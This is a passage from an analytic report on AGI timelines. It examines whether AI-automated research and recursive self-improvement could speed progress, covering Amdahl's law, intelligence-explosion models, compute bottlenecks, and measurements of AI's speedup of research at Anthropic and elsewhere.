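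Some industry leaders now support such limits. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has published two essays calling on developers to pace their progress, the second of which also describes the legislation he wants. Zvi notes that either pacing or a pause would lengthen timelines. Most of the dates in this section leave that possibility out. The models behind the *AI 2027* forecasts assumed no slowdown by governments or companies, and AI Futures Project's August forecasts make much the same assumption. Readers have to add their own estimate of any political delay to get a calendar date. Strict limits on training could keep general AI decades away even if the technical hurdles were small, but only for as long as every country able to train such systems enforced the limits.

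## Whether automated AI research would shorten the wait

Someone can believe that AI lacks important abilities and still expect AGI soon if they think AI will speed up the research needed to add those abilities. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) still holds that models' weak learning makes them less productive, but expects superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person, by 2030.

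Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI helps to build better AI. The argument that it could bring AGI early has four steps:

1. The abilities that AI lacks are research problems, which people would solve eventually.
2. AI can do a growing share of the research.
3. Faster research produces AI that is better at research, so the pace keeps rising.
4. A gap that would take decades to close at the old pace may therefore take only years.

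### What a rising speed does to a 20-year problem

Take again a problem that needs 20 years of research, here at the 2025 pace. At a constant twice that pace, it takes 10 years. Now suppose that research starts at twice the pace and that the speed doubles every year. After *t* years, the amount of research done, counted in years of work at the 2025 pace, is

work done = 2 × (2^*t* − 1) / ln 2

This reaches 20 after about three years. More than half of the work happens in the third year.

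The speed can't keep doubling if AI speeds up only part of the research. Computer engineers know this limit as Amdahl's law. If AI does a share *p* of the work *s* times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, then

overall speed = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

If AI sped up 80% of the work 50-fold, research overall would go 1 / (0.2 + 0.016), or about 4.6, times as fast. Even if AI did that 80% instantly, research would go only five times as fast, because the other 20% would take as long as before.

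In the example, the speed reaches 4.6 after 1.2 years, when 3.8 years' worth of research is done. The remaining 16.2 years' worth takes another 3.5 years at that speed, so the whole problem takes about 4.7 years. The limit adds less than two years to the wait, but only because AI could speed up so much of the work.

| Share of research that AI speeds up 50-fold | Overall speed | Time for the 20-year problem at that speed |
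|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 times | 10 years |
| 80% | 4.6 times | 4.3 years |
| 95% | 14.5 times | 1.4 years |
| 100% | 50 times | 5 months |

The acceleration doesn't have to sustain itself to bring AGI forward by many years. In the formal model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), progress can be rapid without being self-amplifying, and rising research difficulty can end a self-amplifying period. A forecaster who rejects the idea of an intelligence explosion therefore still has to estimate how much automation will speed up research.

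### When progress would feed on itself

In a software-only intelligence explosion, AI progress would keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. Economists study the possibility with a formula that they first used for technological progress in general:

growth rate of *A* ∝ *R*^λ × *A*^(−β)

*A* is the level of AI software, measured by how much a company can achieve with a given amount of computing power, and *R* is research effort. The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. If λ is 0.5, a company needs four times the effort to double the growth rate of *A*. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5 and software has become four times as good, the same effort produces half the growth rate.

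While people do the research, progress slows unless companies keep hiring. Once AI does it, better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, so *R* grows with *A*. If *R* is proportional to *A*, the formula becomes

growth rate of *A* ∝ *A*^(λ − β)

Growth then accelerates if λ/β exceeds 1. If the ratio is below 1, each improvement adds less research effort than the next one requires, and growth slows.

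Researchers can estimate the ratio λ/β from past data. If software improves and research effort grows, both at steady rates, the extra effort must be just enough to offset the rising difficulty, so λ/β equals the rate of software improvement divided by the growth rate of effort. A ratio of 1.2 means that software doubled 1.2 times for every doubling of effort.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects published estimates and adds a new one. Daniel Eth, Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden produced their estimates for the research group Forethought, and Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill published theirs with Epoch AI. Erdil and two colleagues studied computer chess.

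| Estimate of λ/β | Based on | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields of software | None given | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

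Every range reaches down to about 1 or below, so the data don't settle whether an explosion would happen. All the estimates also come from years when computing power was growing fast. If software progress depended on that growth, the true ratio for a fixed stock of chips is lower than estimated.

Whether the ratio is just above or just below 1 makes little difference to the length of the wait. Suppose β is 0.5 and λ is 0.6, a ratio of 1.2. Each doubling of software then takes about 7% less time than the one before, and ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement, take 7.5 times as long as the first. If λ is 0.4 instead, the ratio is 0.8, each doubling takes 7% more time than the one before, and ten doublings take 14 times as long as the first. Only the first case is an explosion, but the waits differ by less than a factor of two. A ratio near the top of the published ranges would make a much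 larger difference. With λ at 0.9 and β at 0.3, the ratio is 3, and ten doublings take less than three times as long as the first.

The formula treats research effort as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can always replace a brilliant one. Tadepalli finds this implausible, since it implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's own model therefore requires AI both to become able to do more of the research tasks and to get cheaper to run on the tasks it can already do. If only the cost falls, the tasks that people still have to do limit the overall speed, as in Amdahl's law. If AI only learns new tasks, the company has to spread the same chips over more work.

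The evidence on cost is almost exactly balanced. AI became about 2.5 times as efficient each year while the staff of leading companies grew about 2.4-fold, a ratio of 1.07. However, estimates of the rate of efficiency growth differ by a factor of ten. The range of tasks seems to grow much faster than an explosion requires, with a ratio of 3.45 where 1 would be enough. Both conditions hold in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, but Tadepalli warns against reading that as the probability of an explosion, because it only reflects the spread of the published evidence.

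The figure for the range of tasks is probably too optimistic. Tadepalli assumes that AI can do any research task shorter than its time horizon, and uses the lengths of 96 METR tasks to represent those of research tasks. On those assumptions, each doubling of the horizon removes about 60% of the work that only people can do. Five doublings, which would take 20 months at four months each, would leave 1% of it. But METR's tasks have clear goals and are marked automatically. If choosing what to study is hard for AI for reasons other than how long it takes, AI won't be able to do it just because its horizon on METR's tasks is longer.

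### How much each gain in capability must add

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), METR economist Cunningham and eight co-authors, including Althoff, try to work out whether current AI already meets the condition. They divide the feedback into three links: more research effort improves algorithms, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI adds to research effort. They express each link as the percentage change in one quantity when the one before it rises by 1%. If the three numbers multiply to more than 1, the acceleration sustains itself.

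Cunningham and colleagues set the first link, between research inputs and the efficiency of algorithms, at 1 because each has roughly tripled every year. For the second link, between efficiency and capability, they measure capability with the ECI. In Epoch's data, a tenfold increase in training compute goes with about 15 more ECI points, or 6.5 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute. They assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute.

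They have almost no data for the third link, so they calculate how large it would have to be. The answer is 1 / (1 × 6.5), or about 0.15. An AI system that scores one ECI point higher than its predecessor would therefore have to raise research productivity by about 15%.

Cunningham and colleagues then compare this with a rough estimate of what has happened. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. Anthropic's staff later reported working four times as fast with AI. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, but meeting the condition would have required about a ninefold gain. They conclude that progress is probably not yet self-sustaining, though the feedback seems to be getting stronger.

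This conclusion is fragile. Changing one assumption at a time gives:

| Assumption changed | Gain needed per ECI point | Gain achieved per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 9% |
| Algorithms improve tenfold a year | 7% | 9% |
| Algorithms improve 2.5-fold a year | 18% | 9% |
| Staff really work twice as fast, not four times | 15% | 4% |
| The whole fourfold gain came with the last 8 of the 16 points | 15% | 19% |

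Both alternative growth rates for algorithms come from published research that Cunningham and colleagues cite. The tenfold figure covers every stage of building a model, while the 2.5-fold figure covers only the first stage of training. The last row is an extreme case, but it shows why an average over more than a year can hide a recent change. Cunningham and colleagues themselves think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. It also concerns engineers' tasks, and speeding those up speeds up research as a whole by less, because research also needs experiments.

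The assumption that research inputs triple each year may already be outdated. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research inputs are now growing faster than algorithms improve, then the first link is below 1, and AI must add more than 15% per point.

The paper also suggests estimating the third link from company budgets, by multiplying the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers by a measure of how far a more capable model can replace extra copies of a weaker one. Older estimates put that measure between 0.15 and 0.3. To reach the threshold, a company would have to spend about half of its research budget on running AI researchers even at 0.3, and all of it at 0.15. No AI company publishes this share, and Cunningham and colleagues include it among the figures they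 would most like to see.

### Chips as well as ideas

Erdil doubts that software alone could drive an explosion, partly because he thinks AI research is about as hard to automate as other remote work. Even if AI took over research first, the work would still need experiments and data as well as thought. If the amount of thinking grew by many orders of magnitude while the chips and data stayed about the same, he expects the AI researchers would soon be waiting for results and the explosion would fizzle.

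The strength of this objection depends on whether research labour and computing power are substitutes or complements. They are substitutes if careful thought can replace experiments, for example by finding a small test that answers the same question as a large one. They are complements if every promising idea still needs a large training run to show whether it works. Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily one can replace the other. A value above 1 means fairly easily, and a value of 0 means not at all.

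The table shows the effect of having 100 times as many researchers with the same chips, assuming labour and computing power are equally important to begin with.

| σ | Total research effort |
|---|---|
| 2.58 | 35 times as much |
| 1 | 10 times as much |
| 0.5 | 2 times as much |
| 0 | No change |

The third row is the same as Amdahl's law with half the work sped up 100-fold.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages over those years. If companies responded by using much more of it per employee, that suggests it can replace labour. On this approach σ was 2.58, so computing power and labour are substitutes.

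But the largest models also grew, so experiments close to their size became more expensive. When Whitfill and Wu counted the number of such experiments instead of raw computing power, they estimated σ at −0.10. In theory σ can't be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0, the value at which experiments and labour are perfect complements.

If σ is above 1, an explosion requires only that λ/β exceed 1. If σ is below 1, an explosion would require ideas to get easier to find as software improves. But if ideas did get easier to find, a fixed staff of human researchers could produce an explosion without any AI, a possibility Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

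Neither estimate is strong evidence. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, one for each company in each year. They had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training. Epoch AI has since estimated that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went on experiments and only 10% on final training runs. Assuming the wrong ratio doesn't affect the estimates if the true ratio stayed constant, but if it changed, the estimate near zero could be badly wrong. The higher estimate is also uncertain, because it fell from above 1 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated computing prices in another way.

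Automated AI researchers could get more out of limited chips by learning to predict the results of large experiments from small ones. If a test at a thousandth of full size is accurate enough, a company can run 1,000 times as many tests on the same chips. Human researchers already do this, so it removes the chip bottleneck only if AI keeps getting better at it. More efficient training doesn't help much by itself, because it reduces the computing power needed for experiments and for the largest models alike. However, a company could put every new chip into experiments if it stopped enlarging its largest training run.

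Small experiments are less useful if an idea works only at large scale. Erdil, who has helped to measure software progress, says that most important innovations seem to be of this kind. James Tillman and Tom Davidson discuss two examples in the Forethought podcast episode *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026). One is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the other is mixture of experts, in which only part of a model works on each word. Research cited by Cunningham and colleagues found that algorithms for the first stage of training improved about 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the largest scale. Over five years, those rates compound to about 8-fold and almost 100-fold.

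In the most extreme version of this problem, better algorithms add nothing until the company has more computing power. Cunningham and colleagues reply in part that developers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they were planning larger models and had little reason to look for others. AI researchers working with a fixed stock of chips might look for methods that suit it. University laboratories, which have little computing power, already do so to some extent.

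Erdil doesn't consider his arguments very strong. In April 2025 he gave about a 10% chance that algorithmic progress would run ten times as fast for at least a few months in the next decade, without the stock of chips more than doubling. He thought such a speedup would be about as likely as not if his arguments failed, which implies he gave them roughly an 80% chance of holding. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Erdil now sees about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029.

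Erdil finds a different kind of feedback more plausible, in which AI automates much of the economy and the extra output pays for more chips, data and research of every kind. This could produce enormous growth, but it would begin only after AI had taken over a large part of people's work, so it would not make that happen much sooner.

Cunningham and colleagues point out that a smaller version of the economic feedback is already running. Better models bring an AI company more revenue and investment, which it spends on chips. The world's AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. Holding chips fixed is the right way to test for a software-only explosion, but the date of AGI also depends on what AI researchers can do with a growing supply of chips.

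### Easy gains that run out

Some improvements work only once, so AI can't repeat the gains researchers have already made from them. Tadepalli's examples are removing duplicate text from training data and finding the right balance between model size and the amount of data. The exponent β already allows for ideas getting harder to find on average, but AI may run out of ideas sooner than people do.

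In July 2026, METR compared an AI agent with human programmers at speeding up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. METR estimated from interviews with contributors that each 1% gain in speed takes about $2,500 of human labour. The agent's first improvements cost far less, but its progress roughly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending, while people could still make further gains with more work. The agent's results come from a single run, so they are better evidence of the pattern than of the exact limit.

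If later models have the same weakness, companies can't make up for it by running more copies, because the copies would find the same easy improvements. Companies would need better models. A new model might find another batch of easy improvements and then stop too, so research would advance in bursts.

AI could also become very good at improving one part of a system while another part limits overall progress. Suppose half the cost of training comes from a process that AI can improve and half from one that it can't. Even if AI cut the first half to nothing, training would still cost half as much as before. Some parts also have a limit on how much they can improve. Software that already uses half of a chip's theoretical speed can at most double its speed by using the chip better.

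### Whether AI can choose the experiments

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) relies less on cheap labour to forecast what would follow automated coding. In this forecast, faster coding helps less and less because an AI company runs out of computing power for experiments. Further acceleration has to come mainly from better research taste, which lets an AI learn more from each experiment, so the company can progress faster on the same chips.

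The forecasters call the most extreme result a "taste-only singularity", in which taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find, so better taste alone makes each doubling of capability come sooner than the last. In their simulations, getting from an AI that matches the best human researcher to one that far surpasses people at everything takes anywhere from a few months to much longer. In some cases, the acceleration dies out until the company gets more chips. The forecasters acknowledge that many of the model's inputs are guesses.

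How a forecaster models the feedback can also change the predicted date by years. In December 2025, AI Futures Project pushed back its median forecast for full automation of coding by three to five years. It attributed most of the change to improvements in its model rather than to new evidence about AI systems. One of these improvements was a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding.

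The models' useless evaluation designs count against the idea that AI will soon have good taste, but there is also some evidence for it. Anthropic compared Claude with human researchers on decisions that come up during AI research. Claude Mythos Preview did better than the people 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for the models Anthropic released in 2025. But choosing the next step in a project is an easier skill to test than deciding which project deserves two years of work.

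If AI never learns to choose research directions, people could keep choosing them. If that takes up 10% of research time and AI does everything else almost instantly, Amdahl's law limits the speed-up to tenfold, so a problem that would have taken 20 years still takes at least two. This assumes that people can make good choices as fast as the results come in. If they have to think about each result for weeks, as they do now, choosing takes up a larger share of the work and the limit is lower.

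### What faster research would help least

Even if AI research is automated, AI could still lack some of what AGI requires. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help AI to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which make it useful in the rest of the economy. The feedback loop in which AI helps to improve AI needs only narrow capabilities. AI could therefore improve faster and faster at mathematics, coding and training models while hardly improving at managing a team.

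The broad abilities may catch up later. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a narrow system working to raise benchmark scores might discover how models can learn from few examples and keep learning during use. That would help in nearly every occupation. AI could also build the practice environments that developers need to train models for other kinds of work. In the Forethought episode, Davidson doubts that either a shortage of data or AI excelling only in the laboratory would stop an intelligence explosion.

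Of the five hurdles, automated research could probably help most with learning from few examples. Researchers can try a new learning method on a small model, measure the result automatically and start again the same day. The main risk is that the best methods work only at large scale. Methods for noticing and repairing errors should also improve quickly in work that can be tested quickly, such as programming.

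Learning on the job is harder to speed up, because some tests of it take a long time. To find out whether an AI learns as much as an employee does in six months at a firm, researchers may have to leave it there for six months. Ten rounds of such tests, each building on the last, would take five years however fast the researchers think. A simulated workplace could shorten the tests, but only if it included the habits and preferences that the AI is supposed to learn.

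Extreme reliability also requires long experience. To be 95% confident that a self-driving car causes a certain kind of crash less than once in 100 million miles, a company needs about 300 million miles without such a crash. That is more than Waymo's fleet had covered without a driver by the end of June 2026. A larger fleet can collect the miles sooner, but someone has to build and pay for the cars. Each major software change may also make some of the earlier evidence out of date.

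Judgment about long projects would also take time to learn, because the results come late. Physical skill requires robots, which companies must build, repair and try out in real places. Simulation helps with both. AI may be able to improve the simulators, but it needs real results to find out where they are wrong.

If five of the 20 years are this kind of waiting and AI speeds up the research in the other 15 tenfold, the problem takes six and a half years instead of two. With a hundredfold speed-up, it still takes more than five. A milestone such as the Superhuman AI Researcher could therefore arrive years before AGI as the FRI panel defines it, which covers occupations that depend on extreme reliability or long-term judgment.

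## Measurements of how much AI already speeds up AI research

How much automated research could shorten the wait for AGI depends partly on how much AI already helps, and the published figures differ widely. In a 2025 experiment, experienced programmers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI. In October 2026, Anthropic employees who used the company's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. AI improved a lot between those dates. Both figures describe people's work, not how fast AI itself is improving.

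### From lines of code to faster progress

Companies and researchers report four quantities: the share of code that AI writes, the time it saves on each task, the output of each researcher, and the rate at which models become more capable. Only an increase in the last translates directly into an earlier date for AGI, and that rate can stay almost unchanged while the other three measures show large gains.

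Suppose AI writes 90% of the code at a company whose researchers used to spend 40% of their time coding. They now spend half as long on it, because they still have to explain what they want and then check and repair the result. Work that took ten hours now takes eight. If the researchers fill the spare time with equally useful work, each of them produces 25% more.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a simple model in which capability comes from better algorithms and larger training runs. Finding better algorithms takes labour and computing power for experiments, which Cotra assumes matter about equally. Algorithmic progress then rises with the square root of labour, so 25% more labour speeds it up by only 12%. If algorithms supply half of all progress and training runs grow as before, the company's AI models improve about 6% faster, even though AI writes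 nine-tenths of its code.

The study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang found a similar loss in practice, since coding activity rose far more than software releases.

### METR's randomised trial

METR's experiment in the spring of 2025 measured how much time AI saved on each task. Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* describes the design. Sixteen developers from major open-source projects chose 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, most of which would take an hour or two. They estimated how long each task would take with and without AI. Each task was then randomly assigned to be done with AI allowed or not allowed. The developers recorded their screens while they worked and reported how long each task took.

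The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They expected AI to shorten the tasks by 24%. Afterwards they believed it had shortened them by 20%, but measurements showed that the tasks took 19% longer with AI, according to the paper's abstract in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. Outside experts had also predicted a reduction, with economists expecting 39% and machine-learning researchers 38%.

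A job that would have taken developers 100 minutes by hand took 119 with AI, but their estimates imply that it felt like 80, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025) describes the slowdown as a snapshot of early-2025 AI in one setting. People who know a large codebase well probably have less to gain from an assistant than newcomers do, and later models are far better. The gap between the developers' estimates and the measured times is more relevant today than the slowdown itself.

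By February 2026, when METR reported new data, the trial had become hard to repeat with newer models because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to join an experiment in which they might have to work without it. If AI doubled the speed of half of all developers and did nothing for the rest, and everyone in the first half stayed away, the trial would show no effect. Results are also biased downward if developers take part but hold back the tasks they would hate to do without AI. The uplift of 1.04 to 1.2 that METR measured is therefore probably too low. Tasks are also harder to time when a programmer has several AI agents working at once, because each hour of the programmer's day is split among several tasks.

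### What the companies count

Anthropic and OpenAI have published their own measures, which cover newer models than METR's trial but mostly count activity. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, and that each engineer was merging about eight times as much code as before. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. METR argues in a note that an eightfold rise in code plausibly corresponds to more than a twofold uplift for researchers.

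The same article reports that Claude could already match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but was much worse at choosing goals, a weakness the code count does not measure. If choosing goals limits a project, faster coding mainly produces more experiments of the kind people were already running.

In September 2026, Anthropic introduced a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index, which estimates the share of AI research and development that Claude leads while people supervise. The estimated share rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so an error in how those models rate research would affect the index.

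Even if the 26% figure is accurate, it could correspond to very different gains in speed. If Claude did its 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go 1 / 0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. If AI also doubled people's speed on the other 74%, research would go about 2.7 times as fast. The speedup could also be close to 1, because AI makes it worthwhile to run checks and minor experiments that people would otherwise have skipped. This extra work raises Claude's share without saving anyone time.

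OpenAI said on 6 September that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People direct the work and set the priorities. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, 2026) adds that people had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed. If people still had to help with half of the 35% that the agents completed in October, the agents finished fewer than one in five alone.

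Outside researchers have tested whether AI agents can carry out a whole study. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A check on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same result. Two cases can't establish a failure rate, and authors may be hard to please when they have already answered a question their own way, though these authors also knew better than anyone what a good answer required.

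### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's November 2026 assessment examines how fast AI capabilities are improving, using data that outsiders had not seen before. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time people worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free.

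The team held about 15 interviews with key staff. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* lists the data the team received, including training compute, headcount, spending on AI agents, and the efficiency of Anthropic's algorithms over time. Anthropic also shared benchmark scores for unreleased models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that METR did not have unrestricted access to those models. METR's analysis therefore depends on Anthropic's scores.

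Most of the METR staff on the project accepted the estimate that the pace has doubled relative to March 2024 to October 2025. The best public evidence for this is the AECI, on which the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). That interval covers statistical error in one analysis. When METR varied the method, the benchmarks and the models included, the estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, though Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that almost every version came out near 2.

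The measured acceleration depends on where the faster period is assumed to begin. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives Anthropic's own calculations from the spring, when Claude Mythos Preview was the newest model. If the faster period begins at Claude Opus 4.5, growth rises from 15.5 points a year to 28.8, which is 1.86 times the earlier rate. If it begins at the next model, Opus 4.6, the ratio is 4.28, because the jump to Mythos then accounts for nearly all of the later growth.

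Todd noted at the time, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, that Mythos was a single data point and that a large increase in training compute might explain the jump. METR has since added three unreleased models, whose training finished between July and October. They make an isolated jump less plausible, because progress has stayed fast since Mythos. According to Infobae, they are also why METR's estimate is above the 1.7 that Anthropic had published with its Haiku 5.5 model. In September, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes the model's abilities and risks, gave an acceleration of at least 1.5. Anthropic's figures support METR's less than they seem to, because they come from the same company's data and probably share most of the same models.

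The philosopher Toby Ord, in a reply that Rodriguez describes, accepts that progress is faster but thinks METR's estimate is too high. Mythos came from a much larger training run, and such runs usually bring a one-off gain. Allowing for that, Ord estimates an acceleration of about 1.4. The old rate was 15.5 points a year, so an acceleration of 1.9 means a gain of about 29 points in a year, and 1.4 means about 22. On Ord's estimate, the one-off gain therefore accounts for roughly 8 points. The difference should be visible by October 2027, since a one-off gain won't add another 8 points.

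METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, which would answer much of Ord's objection if readers could see the data. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied to Ord that the test scores were the main evidence Anthropic allowed METR to publish, not METR's main reason for its conclusion.

METR also found an acceleration of only 1.4 when it included models from all developers, and it offers two possible explanations. Anthropic's figures for its earlier models may have been too low, in which case some of its recent gain is catching up with rivals. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, so that rivals' scores are a poor guide to its progress. Rodriguez reports that Tadepalli, the economist whose work on research feedback appears in the previous section, tried to check METR's result with public data. He expected to cast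 doubt on it but ended up convinced.

| Measurement | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
| AECI, Anthropic's models | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other choices of method and data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| AECI, all developers' models | 1.4 |
| Ord's reading, with a one-off gain for Mythos | 1.4 |
| Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | At least 1.5 |

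The baseline is uncertain too. METR lists reasons why Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually low. If the normal rate was 20 points a year instead of 15.5, the same gain of 29 points would be an acceleration of only about 1.5 times.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

Lifland and colleagues use a factor of 1.7 for AI's contribution, which follows from METR's guess that AI causes perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If an index grows at 1.9 times its old rate, the increase is 0.9 times the old rate, and AI's share of that is 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72. Adding this to the original 1 gives about 1.7. METR's range for the overall acceleration is 1.3 to 3, which would put AI's contribution between about 1.2 and 2.6.

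Anthropic redacted the reasons behind the 80% figure, so the remaining evidence is mostly the timing of the growth and people's accounts of it. The faster growth began around October 2025, when Claude became able to write code alone for hours. One researcher told METR that good research directions had turned up because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks." Here the AI makes up for unreliable work with many quick attempts, and a person decides which result is worth pursuing. METR heard that most of the gain comes from assistance like this, though it saw signs that AI working without people would soon contribute more.

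A hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration, but METR doesn't think such causes explain why it has lasted. The staff surveys also suggest that something other than AI started it. About seven months before the April 2026 survey, employees estimated their average speed-up from AI at only 1.25 times. Even if their estimate was right, progress would have been about 6% faster in Cotra's model. In the same model, the fourfold speed-up they reported in April would make progress 1.5 times as fast, and a twelvefold speed-up would make it about 2.2 times as fast. If AI now accounts for most of the gain, either the other causes faded as AI's help grew or progress is still accelerating, which METR considers possible.

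Cotra works in the other direction, starting with a pace of progress and calculating the labour it would require. The table shows the labour required for several rates of progress, again on the assumption that algorithms supply half of all progress.

| Overall acceleration due to AI | Acceleration needed in algorithms | Research labour needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.6 times as much |
| 1.7 | 2.4 | 5.8 times as much |
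| 2 | 3 | 9 times as much |
| 3 | 5 | 25 times as much |

Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so a company needs still more labour to keep up the pace. Cotra therefore thinks AI may now be multiplying researchers' labour by about ten. That would be like giving researchers ten days for every day that passes. It would help more than having ten people on each project, because people in a large team get in each other's way.

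Ten is close to the twelvefold gain that employees reported, but the agreement means little. The twelvefold figure comes from informal Slack polls, which METR calls very weak evidence because staff answered with little thought and one person's speed-up differs from a whole company's. In its review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey for its sample size and the framing of its questions. Developers in METR's trial overestimated their speed by a factor of 1.5. Dividing twelve by 1.5 gives eight, but nobody knows whether Anthropic's researchers misjudge their speed by the same amount.

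Cotra's argument can also count against METR's conclusion, because anyone who finds a tenfold gain in labour implausible has a reason to doubt that AI alone has nearly doubled the pace. A smaller gain in labour would be enough if AI also helps researchers get more out of each experiment, by catching faulty runs early or finding tests that need less computing power.

If METR is right about both the pace and the cause, its result is also evidence in the dispute about chips. Suppose computing power is a poor substitute for labour, with the elasticity of 0.5 discussed in the previous section. Unlimited labour could then at most double the rate of algorithmic progress, which would make overall progress 1.5 times as fast. A factor of 1.7 from AI would exceed that limit, which suggests that a shortage of experiments constrains research less than this elasticity implies, or that AI has made the experiments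 themselves more productive. An overall acceleration of 1.4 would be within the limit.

### What the redactions hide

METR's full report was about 100 pages long before Anthropic removed most of the key evidence. METR says much of that evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that revealing what drives the speed-up would expose commercial secrets and show other developers how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis "in the coming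 weeks".

Anthropic has reasons to want both a high figure and a low one. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors like fast progress. But its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own safety rules, sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". According to Cotra, Anthropic reaches the threshold when it sees capabilities improving, or expects them to improve, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic has said it would have stronger security and closer monitoring of its own AI development in place by then.

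Anthropic said in its public risk report in August that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated a speedup factor of 1.97 from one of the main indicators in the private report. It also said the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

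In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Early in November, Anthropic said in a share-sale filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic said in a later filing that it had crossed the threshold, judging by the current pace and by what it expected from its next models. This public shift towards METR's position makes it less likely that METR misread the hidden data, but it isn't independent confirmation, since both judgments depend on Anthropic's records.

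The team's prior expectations also count somewhat in its favour. Zvi writes that METR's researchers had not expected a substantial acceleration. This makes it less likely that they found only what they were looking for.

### Well-specified tasks and a single company

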